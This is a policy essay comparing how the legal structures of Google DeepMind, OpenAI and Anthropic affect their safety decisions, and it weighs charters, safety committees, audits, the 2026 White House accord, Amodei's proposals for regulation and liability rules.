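Google DeepMind offers a comparison within the AI industry because its owner, Alphabet, is a conventional company. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the understanding that Google would set up an ethics board and not use DeepMind's technology for weapons. They later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, while trying to catch up with ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

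Google's public promises were just as easy to change. Its 2004 listing documents included the motto "Don't be evil", which was never legally binding. In 2018 the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those limits in February 2025, citing global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. Alphabet's founders hold most of its votes through special shares, so other investors could not have forced this change, and the founders could have kept the limits.

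DeepMind has also done things that serve the public. It gave researchers free access to its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and it has published a safety framework like those of its competitors. An ordinary board can approve such things under the business judgment rule, and Alphabet is profitable enough to afford them easily.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their legal structures affect what they do. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests. The comparison is useful because the three companies face similar costs and competition under different legal forms. OpenAI has also changed its legal form over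 time, which allows a before-and-after comparison of the same company.

Three companies are a very small sample, and OpenAI's need for money grew at the same time as its structure changed, so the two effects are hard to separate. But selection bias should work against Lévesque's conclusion. Founders who care most about safety are the most likely to adopt an unusual structure, so Anthropic should behave better than Alphabet even if the structure has no effect. If Anthropic behaved no better, that would be fairly strong evidence that structure matters little.

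But the companies have behaved differently. Google dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Anthropic refused to drop its own limits for the Pentagon in 2026, at considerable commercial risk. Its refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies resolve every conflict in favour of money, although it does not show that Anthropic refused because of its structure. Lévesque's narrower claim, that structure alone doesn't force a company to keep its promises, is much better supported.

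*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary published two weeks before the report, predicts that stock-market listings will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit and create new opportunities for shareholder activism and securities-law claims. Anthropic's founders hold a majority, so activists can't expect to win a general vote without their support. Investors could still sue over misleading statements about safety, which may make the company's lawyers more careful about what it promises.

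### How growth can help

A growing company can afford safety work that a struggling one would cut. OpenAI now accepts about 20 percent higher computing costs to monitor its most capable training runs, which a startup with three months of cash left would find very hard. Growth has also made Anthropic's bills easier to pay. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but 55 percent of its revenue a year later. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. That stock would be worth about $75 billion at the offering price.

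Success also strengthens a company's bargaining position with investors. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot vote on its directors. Public investors bought more shares than the company first planned to sell, even though the founders can outvote them. A less popular company would probably have had to offer investors board seats or a veto. Being public may also help. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, expects much more information about Anthropic to come out as investors ask questions, and thinks this could matter as much as its formal structure.

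The main weakness of this argument is timing. Anthropic got these terms while demand for its shares was very high. It may need more money after a safety delay has slowed its growth, when investors could demand much more. It could prepare by keeping a reserve of about $35 billion, less than a third of what it retained from the listing, which would cover six months of its contractual commitments at the coming year's rate. The directors could then delay a model without immediately having to raise money. Anthropic has said that it will use the proceeds for general corporate purposes, including computing and infrastructure, which allows such a reserve but does not commit the board to one.

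## One-time structures compared with continuous alignment

Founders can protect a company's mission with a one-time structural fix, which is a legal arrangement, such as a charter clause or a class of shares, that is set early and meant to hold afterwards. They can also use continuous alignment, which means repeatedly checking whether the board, the managers and the daily work still serve the stated mission, and correcting them when they don't.

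Companies combine one-time structures with continuous alignment. Anthropic's trust holds a special share, a one-time structure that the trustees use each time they choose a director, and the company writes a new Risk Report every three to six months. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock is also a one-time structure, while its safety committee reviews successive models. Even an ordinary public benefit corporation has both a charter clause and a report every two years.

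A fixed structure is better at giving someone the power to refuse a dangerous plan, while repeated review better helps that person judge when to use it. Neither provides the money the company needs to keep operating after a refusal.

### The case for fixing structure early

A founder has the most freedom to bind her company before she needs much money. Suppose she sells a tenth of a new company for $5 million. The investors may not care about a special share that lets a trust elect directors, and if they do, she can look for other investors. Five years later she needs $20 billion, and only a handful of investors can supply it. Any of them could refuse to invest if she tries to create such a share then. If the share already exists, they can remove it only with the trustees' consent or whatever large majority the founder wrote into the rules.

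Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup* and founded the Long-Term Stock Exchange, argues for early protection in *Incorruptible* (2026), a book about why companies abandon their founders' purposes. An excerpt, *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech* (Ries, 2026), describes a professor whose laboratory had found a way to design new medicines with AI, using technology that could also design a bioweapon. The professor assumed he could keep the company safe because he would be its chief executive. Ries was on his way to a gathering for another founder, who had lost his job after years of pressure to focus on the share price.

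According to New Books Network's *Eric Ries, "Incorruptible" (Authors Equity, 2026)*, Ries thinks that waiting until a business succeeds is "too late", because success attracts predators. That is a little too strong, since two attorneys general obtained new safety terms from OpenAI in 2025, when it was already enormous, and Anthropic's founders gave themselves a majority of the general vote shortly before listing. But OpenAI's terms took months of pressure from public officials, and Anthropic's change strengthened the founders more than the trust. A founder who waits is therefore relying on unusual bargaining power or a helpful government.

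Ries also points to companies owned by charitable foundations. In an interview with Currie in *Mission control*, he says they have a 60 percent chance of reaching their fiftieth year, compared with 10 percent for other companies. Selection may explain part of the gap, as in the Danish studies. A company can also survive for fifty years without keeping to its original purpose.

### What founders cannot foresee

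Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every situation that may arise, and nearly all long contracts are incomplete. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed why it matters who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

AI companies run into such gaps often. The attorneys general gave OpenAI's safety committee an express power to halt releases, but the company's worst known incident of 2026 happened during a test. Anthropic's safety policy had no separate threshold for hacking when Anthropic built a model whose hacking ability alarmed the company. A founder writing a charter in 2021 would have been unlikely to predict either problem.

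Founders can respond to uncertainty by specifying who will make later decisions while leaving the decisions themselves open, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with special shares. This is sensible, but the founders must then trust people they may never meet to understand risks that don't exist yet. The people in these roles also change, and only one of Anthropic's five original trustees still serves.

If people can amend a commitment, they can also undo it. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status about a year after adopting it, OpenAI dropped its cap on profits, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A permanent rule would avoid this, but it would also preserve mistakes. Suppose a charter permanently required outside testing only for models above a certain size. If small models later became dangerous, the company could skip the tests and still obey its charter.

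A compromise is to allow changes only slowly, in public, and with the consent of someone who does not profit from them. California's right to 21 days' notice before the OpenAI Foundation gives up control is a weak version of this. The argument over Anthropic's failsafe is also about who should be able to change a structure and how easily.

### What repeated review can catch

Supporters of continuous alignment expect companies to drift, including through amoral drift, and want someone to notice early. A reviewer can check whether the board saw and understood the test results that mattered, whether managers' bonuses and contracts reward early launches, and whether staff ran the tests they had promised and acted on the warnings.

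Reviewing only one level of a company leaves gaps. OpenAI had a board-level safety committee when its staff let the Hugging Face test continue, so a review of the committee's membership and meetings might have found nothing wrong. Someone reviewing daily work might have asked why nobody was continuously monitoring such a capable model. But a review of daily work alone might find an excellent testing department and miss that the chief executive had already promised a customer a launch date.

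In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, uses the energy company Enron to show what directors miss when they do not question managers. Enron protected itself against losses through special companies that it had funded almost entirely with its own stock, so the protection would fail if Enron's share price collapsed. Strine thinks the directors would have realised this if they had made managers explain how the arrangement would work when the company needed it.

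He wants directors to see their company's important AI systems in use and to demand explanations without jargon. He also wants them to ask regularly whether some of them should be replaced by people who know more. An AI company's directors could spend a day each quarter watching staff test a model. They would probably learn more from that than from a slide of good test results.

### How reviews fail

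Reviewers can become too dependent on the company they review. Enron had regular outside audits, but its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work such as consulting. People who evaluate AI models face a similar temptation to be lenient, because they need access to unreleased systems, which a company can withdraw, and some may hope to work for the company later.

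A company can also relax its criteria a little at a time. Suppose it tests its first model for 12 weeks and cuts the period by a tenth for each new model. The largest cut is only about eight days, but after six cuts the testing lasts 6.4 weeks. A reviewer who compares each model only with the previous one will report six small changes, rather than a fall of nearly half since the first model. The shorter period may be fine if the tests have become faster, but the company should have to show that they have. Reviewers therefore need a fixed record of the original standard, even if the company is free to adopt a new one.

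Measurement also causes problems. Ries said in his New Books Network interview that companies can make their customer service worse by tracking average hold time on calls. An AI company could raise the share of dangerous requests its model refuses by testing it on requests that are more obviously dangerous. A reviewer who looked only at that percentage would wrongly report progress.

Someone also has to check the reviewers. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The chain of oversight needs to end with a regulator or court that can impose penalties and does not depend on the company for money. Anthropic's trust can approve outside reviewers, but it cannot fine anyone for a careless review.

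### Ries on ethos and structure

Ries thinks that legal structure and internal ethos need each other. He told Currie that founders should first create something worth protecting, with a mission that serves people and principles that make staff determined to carry it out. They should then build a legal structure strong enough to defend it. He says good intentions are not enough because "culture dies, founders leave and missions drift".

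OpenAI's 2023 crisis supports the first half of this view. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of the staff did not share their idea of what the mission required. Etsy's case supports the second half, since the company had a reputation for good conduct but no guardian or special shares when an activist investor arrived.

Ries wants companies to be "mission-controlled", meaning that neither investors nor founders control them. Anthropic only partly meets that standard, because its founders share control with the trust. Ries helped design the trust, so he is not a neutral judge of it. In *Can AI resist corruption?*, early in 2026, he praised it as a form of "constitutional governance" that permanently protects the company's mission. That overstates the protection, because the trust's original terms let a large majority of shareholders change it.

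He also proposes a universal oath for directors, like the Hippocratic oath, that would commit them to their company's mission. An oath might make directors take the mission more seriously, and a universal one would cover companies that have no guardian. But directors don't need a licence, so they couldn't lose one for breaking the oath, as doctors can for breaking their profession's rules. Whoever writes the pledge also gains power over those who must sign it, as Ben & Jerry's directors found with Magnum's code of conduct.

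A yearly statement about specific facts would probably do more good. A director could confirm that she had read the latest test results and the outside review and believed the release plan served the mission. She might hesitate to sign if she had not read them. If she signed anyway, the statement could help a shareholder prove bad faith under the oversight duty.

### A safety committee required by law

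Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level AI safety committee, which they compare to the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. Its three members would be independent directors with expertise in AI safety, from universities, AI laboratories or the private sector. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could list candidates on its website. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost startups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies it.

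The proposal combines both approaches, because the law would require the committee and the audits would recur. A founder could not abolish the committee by amending the charter, but she could move the company to a state without the law, as SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas. The requirement would therefore work much better if many states adopted it. The committee would only recommend the framework, so the full board could presumably overrule it.

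Fan and Nguyen describe the committee as part of a return to a structure that makes safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". Because investors would normally elect its members, the committee would be better at catching dangers that could ruin the company than those that would mainly harm people outside it.

Strine also wants a specialised committee, because audit committees already have too much to do and their members are chosen for financial knowledge. But he thinks companies have come to value independence too much and industry knowledge too little. Fan and Nguyen want all three members to have both qualities, which may be hard to achieve because people who understand the most advanced models have often worked for a company that builds them. One member with recent, disclosed industry ties might be more useful than a third independent expert who cannot follow the test results.

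### A $20 billion offer with a release date

Suppose a public benefit corporation worth $400 billion has $10 billion in cash and spends $2 billion more than it earns each month. Its drug-design model, the one from the earlier examples, needs four more months of testing. A lead investor, whose terms the other investors will follow, offers $20 billion if the company commits to releasing the model in two months.

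The company could probably raise the same amount without a release date, but only at a valuation of $300 billion. Its existing shareholders would then give up 6.25 percent of the company instead of about 4.8 percent, a difference worth about $6 billion at the higher valuation. If the other investors backed out, the company would have one month of cash left when testing ended.

| Design | Who notices | Who can refuse | What refusal costs |
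|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing duty alone | Directors, when they approve the new shares | The board | $6 billion, and perhaps the directors' seats |
| Guardian-elected board | Directors, and the guardians if someone tells them | The board | $6 billion, but investors cannot remove the directors |
| Recurring independent audit | The auditor, if she arrives in time | Only the board, which investors elect | $6 billion and perhaps the directors' seats; an auditor who objects may lose a client |
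| Guardian-elected board with an audit | The auditor and the directors, before anyone signs | The board, with the auditor's findings in front of it | $6 billion and the time the audit takes |

Under the balancing duty alone, the directors might see the release date as one milestone in a long contract written by people who want the money. The law would protect them whether they accepted or refused, but if they refused, the shareholders who elect them would bear the loss of the $6 billion. Many boards would probably accept and add a clause allowing a delay for serious safety problems, though they might then disagree with the investor about what counts as serious.

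Directors elected by guardians can refuse without worrying about the next shareholder vote. That helps only if they know what the missing two months of tests would cover. If the chief executive tells them those tests are routine, they may have no reason to doubt it.

An auditor would know better, but if her next quarterly visit is ten weeks away, the company will have signed the contract and released the model before she arrives. An auditor who works inside the company every day would hear about the new date much sooner, but she still could not turn down the money. If her contract forbids her to speak publicly, she can only warn a board that investors elect.

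The combined design works best if the company also bars anyone from signing a contract that fixes a release date until the auditor has reported on the remaining tests and the board has voted. In this case, the auditor would tell the directors that the tests for virus advice had not finished. They could refuse the deal and give staff a clear reason, or offer to take half the money now and half when the tests end, with no fixed release date. The investor might accept, since a disaster would hurt its investment too.

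None of the designs reduces what the company would lose by refusing. Another $12 billion in reserve would keep it running for six more months, giving it more time to look for better terms. SoftBank's 2025 deadline for OpenAI shows that investors attach deadlines to sums this large, although it concerned OpenAI's legal form and not a launch.

### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

A company can end an audit it arranges for itself when the audit becomes inconvenient. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The requirement does not depend on a company's legal form, so it can cover developers that have no mission guardian.

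But a yearly audit is slow for this industry. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor who arrived the following summer could say whether the company had followed its procedures, but would be too late to stop either release.

The White House has a faster but weaker arrangement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess these controls. An independent board committee should receive everyone's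 reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

This is close to continuous alignment at every level. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have no guardian that could otherwise help keep them aligned. An auditor's written warning to a board committee would also make it harder for directors to say later that they had not known about a problem.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The White House statement, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that same day.

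The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and then wait two years for a report. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) included "police yourselves" in a summary of the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happens, a year of practice with auditors would be useful. Until then, the accord relies mainly on embarrassment, which works better on companies that market themselves as careful.

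### Amodei's proposals and their critics

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei called for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

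Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In the funding example, they could hear about the new release date while the directors still had time to refuse it. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. But it invited them voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave, so there is a strong case for requiring this access by law.

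Dave Karpf had attacked Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure makes serious harm more likely, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei partly answers him in the November essay by asking for legislation, but he still has a conflict of interest because he heads a leading company and is proposing rules for its competitors.

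Trump's adviser David Sacks made a similar complaint from the other side of politics, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But slowing down has some support elsewhere in the industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay.

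Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

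These critics disagree about how dangerous AI is and how fast to build it, but most of their dispute is about what governments should do. Amodei no longer relies on Anthropic's structure to set a safe pace. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that they could pass a bill, though the White House might not welcome it.

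### Why company law can't replace regulation

Strine would not rely on company law alone to protect the public. A fiduciary duty to the public restrains only the companies that accept it. He compares business to a football match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. Companies profited for decades from tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. Their shareholders often got back more than they invested, and the companies never fully paid for the damage.

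He would begin with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm its AI causes even if it was careful. Companies might later earn a defence by showing with reliable evidence that their systems were safe. If the company that released a model had too little money, victims could seek payment from its owners, then from those owners' owners, until they found someone who could pay. In the earlier example, the person who fell ill would no longer have to prove that the company had been negligent, though she would still have to link her illness to the model. Strict liability would give directors a financial reason to be cautious, whatever kind of charter their company had.

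Liability is less useful for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a serious epidemic. Those risks need rules that apply before a company releases a model. Strine worries that companies will spend money on politics to weaken such rules, and he would require a large majority of shareholders to approve a plan for any political spending. At Anthropic, that vote would mean little unless the law excluded the founders' special share from it.

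Rivals without similar duties are a problem even for a company whose structure works perfectly. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that caution at one laboratory does little good if an equally capable competitor does not slow down. The competitor may also attract more investment and hire away engineers who want to work on the most advanced systems. In the funding example, the investor could take its $20 billion to a rival, which might release a similar model with even less testing.

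Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. That seems believable for cheap practices, such as publishing a safety framework, but competitors are much less likely to copy one that costs them $6 billion.

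McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could give companies with stronger governance contracts or lighter regulation. At the extreme, a government could allow only companies with an approved structure to develop AI, perhaps through a federal charter that it could revoke. But they warn that an unusual structure may give regulators a false sense of security. Lighter testing rules for companies with guardians would be unwise at present, because there is little public evidence that guardians improve release decisions. A preference in government contracts would be safer to try, since a mistake would mostly waste money.
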